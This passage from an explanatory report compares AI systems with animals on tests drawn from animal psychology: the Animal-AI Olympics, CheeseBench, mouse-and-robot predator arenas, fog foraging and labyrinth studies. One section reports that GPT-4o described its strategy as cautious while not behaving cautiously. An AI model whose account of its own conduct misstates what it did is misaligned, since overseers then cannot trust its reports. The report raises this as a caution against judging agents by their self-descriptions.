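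A reader objected that cats may be fairly dim but have a general intelligence like ours, only less of it. A patient trainer can teach some cats to follow commands and do tricks. VPT cannot learn to do this because it cannot interact with a trainer.

Cannell replied with two thought experiments. In the first, someone wires a cat's brain into Minecraft so that its commands for moving and looking around work in the game. He doubted that rewards could teach the cat to make diamond tools. In the second, someone trains a system like VPT in a realistic simulation of a cat's life. He thought it could learn to do well.

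The first thought experiment is fairly convincing, but it shows only that VPT is better at Minecraft. The second is about a training method. Even if that method could produce one network that plays Minecraft and another that lives as a simulated cat, neither network would have both abilities. The reader agreed that success in a cat simulation would be very impressive, especially because the AI would lack a cat's instincts.

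After this and other feedback, Cannell put more emphasis on direct comparisons of artificial vision networks with the part of an animal's visual cortex that recognises objects, and of language models with the brain's language areas. He held that the artificial networks compute much the same things in much the same way as these brain areas, and do it better with more data and computation. In his view, this all but rules out the idea that brains have some mysterious advantage.

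The evidence supports a good match for some brain areas, including the mouse visual cortex. Cannell's phrase "same way" is harder to defend for image recognition in general, because many networks have relied on texture. But even a perfect artificial visual cortex would only recognise things. A cat also has to decide whether what it sees is worth chasing and whether it is hungry enough to chase it.

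### How closely does ability follow computing power?

Recent figures from AI companies suggest that computation is a poor guide to ability even among similar systems. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in response to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that developers agree on limits based partly on *pretraining loss*. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

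Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credits rapid improvement in algorithms and argues that training computation is no longer enough to indicate what a model can do. The total was "considerably less" in many cases, according to a line quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply there points out that the statement covers most of the models, not all, so the largest may have used more.

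Pretraining loss should track ability more closely than raw computation does, because it measures what the first stage of training achieved. But it does not measure the effect of the second stage, reinforcement learning. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Radar Digital cautions that the companies measured loss on different data and that the models were tested for ability under different conditions. The three Claude models are better evidence because they at least came from one company.

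Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress had sped up, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A chart of training computation alone would not have predicted this gain, because it came from a change in how developers trained and used models.

The abilities themselves have no agreed unit. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that any claim about the size of an improvement needs a scale on which one extra point always means the same amount of "better", as an extra degree does for temperature. No such scale exists for AI. Shor's comparison has the same problem, because nobody can say how much better 72.8% on one set of pictures is than a converted 55% on another.

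These figures are for language models, and mostly for their training, so they do not directly test the bee estimate. But they undermine the assumption that equal computation produces equal ability. If that assumption fails for models built by the same company with similar methods, it is unlikely to hold between a model and an animal.

Estimates of computing power can still help show whether hardware limits artificial animals. Even with the highest inputs in the table, a bee's whole brain needs only about 10¹² FLOP/s, and a high-end graphics card can do roughly a hundred times that. A bee-sized drone could not carry such a card, but engineers could leave the computer on the ground and control the drone by radio. They would still need a program that does what the bee does. A shortage of computing power therefore probably does not explain why nobody has built a machine with a bee's full range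 of behaviour.

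## How does AI do on tests adapted from animal psychology?

A count of operations can't show what a system does, so researchers also give AI the tests that psychologists use on animals. In a 2019 competition, even the best programs did worse than most children on such tests. In 2026, a language model beat a reference score for rats and mice on a different set of tests. AI improved a great deal between the two dates, but the later tests were also easier in one way, because the models read a text map instead of looking at a scene.

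### Turning an experiment into software

In a hidden-food task, an experimenter puts food under one of several cups while an animal watches, and the animal passes if it searches under the right cup. Psychologists use the task to study object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for software.

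A ball in a square arena replaces the animal. It can roll forwards and backwards and turn six degrees at a time, and it sees through a simulated camera at its position. A wall replaces the cup, and the food is a green sphere that earns points on contact. The software holds the ball still at the start, drops the sphere behind the wall and then releases the ball. The score falls slightly with every time step, which imitates how laboratories withhold food before a test so that the animals will hurry. The ball passes if it reaches the food with enough points left.

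*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper with the same main title, sets three conditions for a good experiment. The animal must already meet the task's basic requirements, such as being able to move and wanting food. It must need the skill under study to succeed. And the experimenter must remove other clues, such as the smell of the food.

Smell is easy to rule out in software, where the food is an odourless green sphere. But an untrained program can't steer and has no reason to approach food, so the simplest tests only check whether it can fetch food in plain sight. A program that habitually searches on the left could also pass by luck. Researchers guard against this by varying positions, sizes and colours, and the environment's library now includes over 12,000 object-permanence tasks.

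The conversion leaves out most of the animal's body. The ball can push things but cannot hold them, and it never has to keep its balance. *Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024) describes a version with a four-legged, eight-jointed body and a test on rough ground, but reports no scores for any agent.

### The 2019 competition

The environment first came out for the Animal-AI Olympics, which attracted over 60 entries, according to GoodAI's *Animal-AI Olympics results* (2020). *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) explains that the organisers thought machine learning still lacked general intelligence and common-sense reasoning. They wrote 900 tasks, made up of three variants of each of 300 tests, and sorted them into ten levels. Entrants knew which kinds of wall, ramp and food the tests would use and could train their programs on any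 arrangement of them, but the tests stayed secret.

A small experiment by Beyret and colleagues shows why the secrecy mattered. They trained one agent only on mazes with a two-by-two layout and another in arenas with a growing number of randomly placed walls. The first agent solved 99% of new two-by-two mazes, compared with 64% for the second. In circular mazes, which neither had seen, the first solved 41% and the second 39%, so the first agent's near-perfect score came mostly from practice with one kind of maze.

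Halfway through the Animal-AI Olympics, the best entries scored around 40%. They did best at navigation and choosing between rewards, and worst at planning ahead and keeping track of hidden objects. The competition's website also gives results for 30 tests of delayed gratification, in which an agent should ignore a small reward and wait for a better one. The best program passed 16 of them, and the top ten teams averaged 34%.

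That program was Trrrrr, which won the competition. Its developers had given it extra reward for moving up or down, so that it would look for ramps. An entry could therefore contain a good deal of human insight about the arena. The extra reward did not always help, since Trrrrr later failed two ramp tasks that the runner-up, ironbar, passed.

The organisers wrote that nematode worms could solve some of the easier tests, while only animals such as crows and chimpanzees could solve the hardest. They were referring to laboratory experiments with physical equipment, so the competition had no animal baseline measured on its own simulated tasks.

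### Children in the same arena

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) directly compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the competition's programs on 40 of the tasks, four from each level. After a short video and some practice rounds, the children played the tasks as a computer game, using the arrow keys. They had twice as long as the programs, to allow for their slower reactions.

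On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the programs 34%. The table shows how often a randomly chosen program would outscore a randomly chosen child, with ties counting as half. A figure of 50% would mean the two groups did equally well.

| Level | What the agent must do | Program outscores child |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Collect food in an open arena | 35% |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the better reward | 43% |
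| 3. Static obstacles | Get round walls, some of them transparent | 3% |
| 4. Avoidance | Reach food without touching harmful areas | 17% |
| 5. Spatial reasoning | Work out where food is from where it is not | 13% |
| 6. Generalisation | Repeat earlier tasks with different colours | 10% |
| 7. Internal modelling | Keep going when the lights go out | 19% |
| 8. Object permanence | Find food that has gone out of sight | 5% |
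| 9. Numerosity | Choose the place with more food | 14% |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Move an object to get at the food | 25% |

The differences on the first two levels could be due to chance, but those on the other eight are too large. A program that was good at fetching food usually failed when a wall was in the way. Both groups did badly on the last level, so the 25% there is not a sign of strength.

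Some programs seem to have relied on shortcuts. The programs' scores differed sharply between normal and oddly coloured arenas, even though the
 task of fetching food was the same in both. The program Trrrrr could get round a Y-shaped fence to reach food inside it, but failed when it started inside the fence and the food was at the tip.

The best programs, Trrrrr and ironbar, each did about as well overall as a child who outscored 22% of the others, but they matched or beat the average child on some tasks. Both succeeded in radial arm mazes with four and six arms, where the average child's score was close to the pass mark. Ironbar also waited for the better reward in a delayed-gratification task that the average child failed.

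Beyret and colleagues had put human performance at close to 100%, but children scored much lower. Older children did not clearly do better than younger ones, but those with experience of joystick games tended to score higher. The test therefore partly measured skill with the controls.

Later, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues tested Dreamer-v3, a reinforcement learning program that learns a world model. They trained it on 300 of the 900 tasks, one variant of each test. It would still have come only 25th out of 64 in the competition. A program with simple hand-written rules would have come 27th, and one that moved at random would have come 60th.

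Voudouris and colleagues think that Dreamer could score higher with more training and a better order of practice tasks, so its result doesn't show that world models are useless for these tasks. It trained for 25 million steps, compared with 70 million for Trrrrr, though ironbar needed only 20 million. In a simpler test, where an agent had to press a button to release food, Dreamer did significantly better if it first practised right in front of the button and then from further and further away, much as animal trainers teach a behaviour in stages.

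### Language models in the arena

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, gave the same 40 tasks to three language models that could also take in images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. None had special training for the arena. Each model received a picture of what was in front of it and replied with short commands, such as "go forward 10" or "turn left 90 degrees". The software carried these out and sent back a new picture. Each model tried every task three times, for a total of 12 attempts per level.

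The models completed some of the tasks on the first two levels, had scattered successes on levels 5, 6 and 8, and scored close to zero on the rest. The children did better than the models on every level, and no model outperformed the competition's top ten programs on any level. Showing the models a worked example made no notable difference overall, although GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3.

The awkward controls make it hard to tell how much of this was a lack of physical understanding. A model that turned halfway round received no picture until it had finished, so it could miss food beside it. Models often lined up almost correctly with the food and then rolled past it. The instructions also prohibited turns of less than 25 degrees. A model pointing 12 degrees to one side of food 20 units away will miss it by about four units, and to correct its aim it would have to combine two larger turns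 in opposite directions. The children could make a small correction at any moment.

Another difference was that the children could learn from one task to the next, while the models started each task afresh. Mecattaf and colleagues considered letting a model keep all 40 tasks in its input, but this would have cost too much. All three models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do in the arena.

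### Nine rodent experiments as text

The benchmark *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, April 2026) presents nine classic rat and mouse experiments as grids of text characters rather than pictures. A hash sign marks a wall, and an arrow shows the model's position and direction. The model can move forward, turn left, turn right or stay where it is.

The same instructions for all nine tasks tell the model that it is in a behavioural experiment and should collect as much reward as possible. They include general advice, such as repeating what earns reward and keeping track of its position, but do not state the goal of any task. The model has to discover that pressing a lever earns reward or that one chamber is better than another. It sees its last five observations and actions, can choose up to eight actions at a time, and can keep notes of up to 500 characters.

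| Experiment | What the animal has to do | Rodent reference |
|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | Swim to a hidden platform | 85% |
| Barnes maze | Find the escape hole among decoys | 80% |
| Star maze | Reach the goal in a maze with five arms | 80% |
| T-maze | Choose the correct arm | 80% |
| Radial arm maze | Collect all the food without searching an arm twice | 70% |
| Delayed non-match | After a pause, choose the option not shown before | 80% |
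| Operant chamber | Press a lever for food | 90% |
| Shuttle box | Change compartments at a signal, before a shock | 70% |
| Place preference | Prefer the chamber where rewards came | 75% |

The rodent reference scores average 78.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 (86.7%), GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 (both 82.2%), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (81.1%) scored higher. The best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 68.0%. Moving at random scored 38.0%, so some of the tasks are fairly easy to pass by luck.

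The open-weight models Bugaud tested had 3 to 72 billion parameters and came from older model families, so the gap between them and the leading models doesn't measure how far open models in general lag behind. Size didn't explain much within the Qwen family, where the 72-billion-parameter version scored 58.5%, less than the 7-billion-parameter version. Developers have released stronger models than Opus 4.7 since April, so its score probably isn't the highest that language models can achieve.

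On this benchmark, a simple reinforcement learning program scored 98% in the operant chamber and 100% in the shuttle box, but it failed every maze. Its average was 31.2%, below that of random movement.

### The maze with eight arms

The radial arm maze separated the models most clearly. Eight arms lead from its centre, and four contain food. An animal in the maze has to remember where it has been, because there is no food left in an arm it has emptied. Open-weight models succeeded in at most 10% of trials, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 90% and Opus 4.7 in 100%.

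All the models used the same interface, so the improvement must come from the models themselves. Bugaud concludes that the smaller models' failure was not due to a basic limit of this kind of neural network. One newer model, GPT-4.1, still scored 0%, apparently because it mostly stayed where it was.

A rat has to remember its past choices, whereas a model can write "north arm empty" in its notes and read that back later. Using the notes still takes some skill, because the smaller models had the same notes and failed, but it is closer to keeping a good list than to remembering a route. The scoring rule may also differ. In the rodent figure, a trial is a success only if the animal collects everything without a repeat visit, while the software has no explicit penalty for repeats.

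The AI systems Trrrrr and ironbar had already passed versions of this maze with four and six arms, using camera images. Opus 4.7's result was new because a general-purpose language model solved the maze without being trained for it or told the goal.

In the shuttle box, the leading models did worse than the smaller ones. One open-weight model reached 95%, but most leading models scored between 10% and 40%, well below the rats' 70%. Bugaud suggests that they were too cautious about acting early and so used up much of each 50-step trial. If Opus 4.7 was within that range, its overall score of 86.7% means it averaged at least 92.5% on the other eight tasks. So a model can beat the average rodent reference while being much worse than a rat at learning to avoid a shock, which is a serious weakness for anything that has to stay alive.

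### How solid is the comparison with rodents?

No rat or mouse has a score on these text grids, so Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published learning curves. These often measured something other than success rate, such as the length of a swim or the number of errors. He converted each measure into success or failure and estimated how often trained animals would succeed. He calls the results order-of-magnitude reference points, which are too rough to show whether 86.7% is really better than 78.9%.

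The reference scores also depend on which animals were used. The 70% for the shuttle box comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, while rats that hadn't reached only about 53%. The software's download page, PyPI's *CheeseBench*, gives the same percentages as the paper but cites different experiments for several of them. It also lists the 80% for the delayed non-match task at session 3, while the paper lists it at session 30.

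The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because the rodents were measured after several training sessions, whereas the models had to work out each task during the test. On the other hand, a language model's training data may have included descriptions of the Morris water maze, which could have helped it.

The default view is a map from above, which a mouse never gets. In the real water maze, the animal has to use landmarks around the pool to learn where the platform is hidden under the surface. The text version marks the platform with a visible symbol. Bugaud found that a simple path-finding program could read the symbol and succeed every time, so a high score on this task is weak evidence of spatial memory.

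Each model also tried every task in three views: from above, from above but centred on itself, and in a rough first-person view drawn in text characters. The overall score counts only the best view for each task, which raises scores even if the views make no difference. Suppose a model's true success rate is 70% in all three views, and it gets ten trials in each. The best of its three results will average about 82%, above the rodent reference. Counting only the first view lowers the models' scores by roughly 5 to 15 points, and a drop of that size would put Opus 4.7 somewhere between 72% and 82%.

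The leading models' scores on single tasks are also rough, because each is based on only ten trials. A model that succeeds in nine out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98% (95% confidence interval). Even ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 72%, close to the rodents' 70% in the radial arm maze. Still, chance can't explain the difference between scores of 100% and 10% in that maze.

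Finally, the score depends heavily on the scaffold. When Bugaud varied the settings for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 15 trials per task, the model's average score ranged from 20% to 57%. It did best when given only its latest observation and action, and worst when it had to choose 16 actions at a time. Some of this range may be noise, because runs that apparently used the same settings scored 31.1%, 41.5%, 45.9% and 46.7%. Bugaud rightly describes the benchmark as a test of the model and its interface together. Results in animal tests also depend on the apparatus, such as the width of a tube, but in this benchmark the experimenter also decides how much the subject can remember.

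### Many tests, but not one life

Opus 4.7 has mixed results on the checklist for an integrated agent. It does well on the first question because a single model attempted all nine experiments. The answer to the second is only partly yes, because finding a platform, pressing a lever and avoiding a shock are different problems for a rat, but for the model each consists of reading a grid and choosing among the same four actions. The experiments also never combine feeding, fleeing and exploring.

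The tests provide almost no evidence about shared memory or lasting learning. A good agent might use what it learned about lighting or walls in one arena when it enters the next, but the standard procedures don't require or measure this. In the 2024 study, the models could not have done this because each task began with an empty record.

These tests include competing goals only in a simple form. One Animal-AI task offers a large reward beyond a harmful area and a small one that is safe to reach. The agent Trrrrr chose well, but another agent, ironbar, did not. However, the designers scored food and harm on a single points scale, and the right choice never changed. A hungry mouse accepts more danger than a well-fed one, so a test of whether an agent can weigh goals according to its current needs would have to vary the agent's condition while keeping the arena the same.

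The trials are too short to test whether an AI can manage without human rescue. A CheeseBench trial lasts at most 500 steps, and then the software sets up the next one however badly the last one went, whereas an animal stuck in a corner gets no such reset.

Researchers could build a harder test from the same parts. Animal-AI can move an agent from one arena to the next within a single episode, and it has a health bar that runs down over time and recovers when the agent eats. An experimenter could link a few dozen tasks so that an agent that spent too long on one would starve before the next. Some later tasks could depend on places or dangers from earlier ones. The experimenter could then compare the agent with a reset copy to measure how much it had gained from its experience.

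## How do mice and AI agents behave in the same task?

CheeseBench's rodent scores were estimated from other experiments. It is fairer to give animals and AI agents versions of the same task and record what each does. In the most detailed comparison of this kind, mice and agents succeeded about equally often but behaved very differently during the task.

### Crossing an arena with a predator in it

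In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) had eight thirsty mice cross a hexagonal arena full of obstacles to reach water. A robot chased them and blew a puff of air at any mouse that came within 27.5 centimetres. When the mouse was in view, the robot drove towards it. Otherwise it went to a random spot that it couldn't see, so a mouse could hide but the robot might still find it.

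Han and colleagues then trained RL agents in a simulated copy of the arena. An agent received +1 for reaching the water and −1 for a puff. The two amounts were equal in size because both are mild experiences for a mouse. The agent was always given its own position and the distance to the water, but it was given the robot's position only when the robot was in view. Four times per simulated second, it chose a spot to move to or stayed where it was. The main algorithm, TD-MPC2, learns a world model and uses it to compare possible actions a few steps ahead.

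| | Mice | RL agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the water without capture | 86% | about 80% |
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% |
| Paths that followed walls | about 70% | 0% |
| Runs that began with a wait | 27.7% | 0% |
| Average run, in quarter-second steps | 14.04 | 7.09 |

The mice often paused at the entrance or behind an obstacle when the robot was out of sight, while the agents headed straight for the water. The mice avoided the robot after a single puff, but the agents typically needed several. Agents trained with two other RL algorithms became just as reckless after enough training, so the behaviour was not specific to TD-MPC2.

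The places visited by the mice and the agents overlapped by only 20.9%, in large part because the agents visited so little of the arena. If overlap means the share of all visited places that both groups visited, it could not have exceeded about 28%, even if the mice had visited every place the agents did.

### Two changes that made the agents cautious

Han and colleagues then tried to make the agents behave more like mice. The agents learn by repeatedly sampling a store of past experiences. Han and colleagues multiplied the penalty in the stored bad experiences by 200 to imitate how trauma affects animals. In short trials, learning also went best when bad experiences made up half of each sample. The agents now spread out more and followed walls more often, but they still did not wait at the entrance.

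The other change used the agent's own estimates of how well each possible action would turn out. These estimates are usually similar, but they spread out when the robot appears or approaches, because one move may lead to safety and another to a puff. Han and colleagues subtracted a penalty for this spread from the value the agent learns to expect:

target = r + γ [Q(s′, π(s′)) − α Var Q(s′, a)]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, and the discount γ reduces the value of later rewards. *Q*(*s*′, π(*s*′)) is the estimated value of the action the agent would choose in the next situation, *s*′. The last term is the variance of the estimates across all possible actions *a*, multiplied by a number α that sets how cautious the agent is. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations where a lot depends on choosing the right action.

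An existing method that penalised every surprise did not make the AI agents wait. Han and colleagues suspect that it also discouraged useful changes, such as moving from danger to safety.

With both changes, the agents waited at the start of 32.4% of runs and took 13.89 steps on average, close to the mice's figures. Their overlap with the mice rose from 20.9% to 86.1%, but this measure counts only which places the agents visited, not how often or in what order. The modified agents still used the middle of the arena more than the mice did. Their data were also pooled from two agents trained with different values of α, which could widen the range of places visited.

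Han and colleagues designed the changes to reproduce what they saw in the mice, so the resemblance does not show that mice learn this way. Training was also unstable, and the cautious behaviour appeared only with particular settings. They call the method a proof of concept.

In a separate test, agents learned from recordings of the mice. Simple imitation worked poorly in situations that were rare in the recordings, but a method called implicit Q-learning reproduced both the paths and the waiting. An artificial agent can therefore learn to wait like a mouse, although ordinary training in the arena did not produce this behaviour.

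### A language model in the mouse's place

Han and colleagues also used GPT-4o to control the simulated mouse. At every step, the model received a picture of the arena and a written description of the task, and returned one short move and a line explaining its strategy. Like the RL agents, it entered the arena without waiting. One explanation read "moving cautiously towards the goal", but its behaviour was not noticeably cautious. It took evasive action once the robot was in view.

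This is a useful warning against judging an agent by its own account of its behaviour. But the trial was small, because each run cost money, and it tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The instructions may also have encouraged the model to keep moving. It was told to make exactly one move each time, with no mention of waiting, and the sample reply it was given described moving towards the goal. A mouse also arrives thirsty and wary, while the model was told only to reach a green dot and avoid a blue one.

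### Was it a mistake to take the risk?

Han and colleagues describe the RL agents as lacking an instinct for self-preservation. But the only penalty for a puff in training was the loss of one point, so perhaps taking risks was the correct solution to the problem the agents were given.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent can take a short path of 7 steps with a 20% risk of a puff, or a long path of 14 steps with a 15% risk. Reaching the water is worth +1 and a puff −1, and each step of delay multiplies the value of the outcome by 0.95. The short path is worth (0.80 − 0.20) × 0.95⁷, or about 0.42, and the long path is worth (0.85 − 0.15) × 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.34, so the agent should take the short path despite its higher risk.

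The answer depends heavily on the numbers, as the table shows for the same two paths.

| Penalty for a puff | Discount per step | Short, risky path | Long, safer path |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| −1 | 0.995 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| −200 | 0.995 | −37.8 | −27.2 |

The real agents had a discount of 0.995, which makes them much more patient than the agent in the example. For them, doubling the path from 7 steps to 14 is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from 20% to below about 19%.

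The mice may have had the better strategy by the agents' own scoring. If every failed run ended in a puff, the mice's 86% success in about 14 steps would score about 0.67, against 0.58 for the agents' 80% in about 7 steps. So impatience does not explain the agents' behaviour well. Perhaps the mice were better at dodging, and waiting would have helped the agents less. Or perhaps the agents learned a strategy that worked fairly well and never tried waiting often enough to learn that it scored higher. Han and colleagues report how closely the modified agents resembled mice, but not how often those agents succeeded, which would help to settle this.

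Multiplying the penalty by 200 changes the problem. When the penalty for a puff is 200 times the reward for water, almost any reduction in risk justifies a few more steps. This may be closer to the problem a mouse's instincts evolved to solve, since a real predator can kill it. The mice's caution added less than two seconds to a run, a small delay compared with the danger of being eaten, though the puffs in this arena were harmless.

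A mouse also has reasons to move around that the agents did not have. *Mice actively seek better views to make visual decisions* (EPFL, 2026) describes mice that moved to get a more informative view of partly hidden objects. Some of the mice's wandering in Han and colleagues' arena may also have served to gather information. Gathering information earned the agents no reward unless it helped them reach the water.

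Other experiments suggest that agents can become more animal-like when the task favours it. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) trained agents to earn rewards using noisy information that changed over time. The agents' decisions and network activity came to resemble the decisions and brain activity of primates. Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022) trained mice and RL agents on the same task of sensing and moving, and found that the best agents had learned internal representations that resembled activity in the mouse brain.

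Taking risks is therefore not a defect in every RL agent, and a designer can reduce it by changing the reward. But the need for a designer to do this matters when judging whether AI matches a whole animal. In the experiment by Kamath and colleagues, hunger changed how much danger a mouse would accept, without anyone adjusting the mouse. The agents in the arena never got thirstier, and the penalty for a puff stayed fixed.

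### Foraging in fog

The Mouse vs. AI competition, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, tested whether agents could cope with poor visibility. *Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) describes the task. A mouse runs on a floating foam ball with its head fixed, surrounded by screens showing a virtual landscape of trees, shrubs and moving shadows. It has five seconds to reach a grey object about as bright as its surroundings, and gets a drop of water if it succeeds. AI agents do the same task using low-resolution greyscale images. They earn 20 points for reaching the object and lose a point for each step that doesn't reach it.

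Entrants could train their agents in clear conditions and in fog. The organisers then tested the agents in both, and under three other visual disturbances that they kept secret. An agent's score was the average of its mean success rate across the five conditions and its success rate in the worst one. The mice had trained only in clear conditions before facing any disturbance, according to the training guide on the competition's website, Mouse vs. AI (2025).

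The organisers had reason to expect the mice to do better. An earlier study, *Uncovering behavioral strategies* (Schneider, 2025), reported that mice and RL agents learned the task within a few hundred trials, moved at similar speeds and developed a random preference for turning one way. But the mice coped significantly better with most of the visual disturbances.

The winning entry came from a team in Ho Chi Minh City. Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, report these results for some of the networks they tried:

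| Network | Average success | Success under disturbance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, with gating and normalisation | 96.8% | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| Two layers | 94.2% | 89.0% | 91.6% |
| Four layers | 91.4% | 84.0% | 87.7% |
| 24 layers | 81.0% | 51.0% | 66.0% |

Pham and colleagues define the two success rates slightly differently from the organisers, as performance in standard and in disturbed conditions. Under either definition, the winning agent's performance fell very little when visibility got worse, while the deepest network's fell a great deal.

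They think small networks did better because these had less room to memorise details of the training scenes. That is plausible, but the larger networks may also have been harder to train. Adding rain, fog and darkness to the four-layer network's training images lowered its score from 87.7% to 59.8%, even though this should have prepared it for bad conditions. Normalisation, which keeps image brightness on a consistent scale, raised the winning network's score by 3.6 points, so its robustness didn't come from simplicity alone.

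It is hard to say whether the winner beat the mice. Expert mice routinely succeeded in more than 70% of trials, but 70% was the minimum for counting as an expert, not an average. Schneider and colleagues say that the mice kept high success rates under the disturbances, but don't give the rate for each disturbance. An agent that succeeds at least 94% of the time probably matches or beats mice at this task. But it had practised in fog, and its developers could try many designs and compare their scores.

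### The better forager was not the better model of a mouse

The competition also tested how well each network's internal activity predicted activity in the visual cortex of mice doing the task. The organisers showed each trained network what the mice had seen, then used the network's activity to predict the responses of thousands of neurons. The score was the average correlation between predicted and actual responses.

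Here Pham and colleagues' best score, 0.1517, came from a larger network with 16 convolutional layers (layers that detect patterns across an image) and 17.8 million parameters. Their small foraging network, with 1.4 million parameters, scored 0.1451. The ranking supports their conclusion that the best network for the task need not be the most brain-like, but the difference is small. A version of the large network trained for only 60,000 steps, about a twentieth as long as the best version, still scored 0.1467. This suggests much of the large network's advantage came from its structure and not from getting better at foraging.

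Both correlations are low, partly because single-neuron activity is noisy. With correlations this low, a network could find the object as reliably as a mouse while processing the scene differently.

### How quickly mice learn a maze

Success rates after training also don't measure how much practice each learner needed. The mice in the foraging competition needed about 13 sessions to become experts, including time to get used to the apparatus. Mice learn much faster when they can explore freely.

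The labyrinth built by Rosenberg and colleagues had 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, one of which supplied water. Mice explored it in darkness for a night, without training or guidance. All ten thirsty mice found the water within about 33 minutes. After about ten rewards, they had learned the six turns from the entrance to the water, with three directions to choose from each time. In one of the slower laboratory tasks, turning a steering wheel towards a light, a mouse needs about 10,000 attempts over several weeks and still makes many mistakes.

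The mice did not seem to be following a scent trail. When Rosenberg and colleagues rotated the maze by 180 degrees, so that any marks on it pointed to the wrong place, three of the four mice tested went to the water first, and the fourth found it after one wrong visit. Most mice also learned the way out without practising it. On their first trip into the maze, they went all the way to a dead end and then took a direct route home, usually not the way they had come.

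Thirsty mice spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring, even after they knew where the water was. Exploring let them learn direct routes to the water from many parts of the maze, not only from the entrance, although it looks wasteful if we count only the water they got.

Some of this skill is probably inherited. All 19 mice had almost the same habits at junctions, such as alternating left and right turns, and these habits alone accounted for about 87% of their efficiency in exploring. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the habits may be genetic, since mice naturally live in tunnels.

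### People and AI in the same maze

In *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?*, Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned this labyrinth into a computer game. They let human players see only a short distance ahead, to imitate a mouse feeling its way in the dark. The players collected an average of 16.4 rewards in an hour, and the mice collected 18.6. Some people and some mice improved suddenly, as if they had just understood the layout.

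The people explored less once they knew the way. Some followed the walls because they had heard that this solves mazes, but it slowed them down. The people also played for money and got an extra reward for returning home, while the mice returned without an extra reward. Even so, people and mice were much more alike in this task than in the usual laboratory tasks, which people learn in seconds and mice in days.

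The AI agents did worse than the mice. Guimarães and colleagues tested DQN, a standard reinforcement learning program, and OpenAI's language model o1-mini. When the agents received only a description of the squares next to them, neither earned any rewards. This version was particularly hard for DQN because the junctions look alike, and standard DQN has almost no memory to help it tell them apart.

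Guimarães and colleagues then gave both agents their coordinates and direction, a substitute for an animal's sense of how far it has moved. DQN learned the best route after 100,000 steps, which took one minute on a graphics chip. The language model collected a few rewards in 600 steps, fewer than the average person or mouse in a similar period. Its run took about seven hours, cost $15 and ended when the record of its moves became too long for its input.

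DQN therefore took far more steps than a mouse but far fewer minutes. An agent's step, however, could be just a quarter turn on the spot, while each counted decision took the mouse to the next junction. The mouse's advantage is clearest where experience is hard to get. A program can take 100,000 steps in a simulation, but a robot that kept bumping into walls over that many steps would need a lot of repairs.

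These two agents are also a weak sample of AI. Guimarães and colleagues point out that Dyna, an older RL method that learns a model of its surroundings, could easily solve this grid. Newer language models might do much better than o1-mini, since Opus 4.7 got a perfect score in CheeseBench's eight-arm maze.

### What a success rate leaves out

Similar success rates can hide different behaviour. Judged by success rate alone, the agents in Han and colleagues' arena were nearly as good as the mice (80% against 86%), but those figures leave out the waiting, the wall-following and most of the exploration. The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* makes the same point about complex tasks in general, where many different strategies can earn a good enough reward.

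*Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* (Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan, 2025) compared how rats and an image-recognition network recognised objects that changed in size, position and rotation. As an object's appearance changed, the rats relied on the same features more consistently than the network did. The percentage of correct answers would not show this difference, which could matter a great deal when an object appears in an unfamiliar way.

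Changing the task after training could reveal such differences. In the arena, an experimenter could move the water, block the most direct path or make the robot faster. A mouse that has visited most of the arena may already know another route or a good place to hide, whereas an agent that has learned one quick way through the middle may have to start learning again. If the agent adapted just as well as the mouse, the mouse's extra exploration would look much less important.

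## Has anyone simulated a whole animal?

Nobody has yet built a simulated animal that can do everything a living one does. Several teams have made artificial flies, fish and rats that move convincingly and do a few of the things the real animals do. In autumn 2026, researchers ran models of a fly's whole central nervous system in simulated bodies. The models produced reflexes and some commands, but no coordinated walking or stable flight.

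Researchers can simulate a whole animal in two ways. They can copy its nervous system, starting from a *connectome*, a map of its neurons and their connections. Or they can build a simulated body and train an artificial network, usually by reinforcement learning, to move it as the animal would. A good copy might produce behaviour that nobody planned, because the behaviour would come from the animal's own wiring. A trained network doesn't require a map, but its designers have to choose which tasks to train it on.

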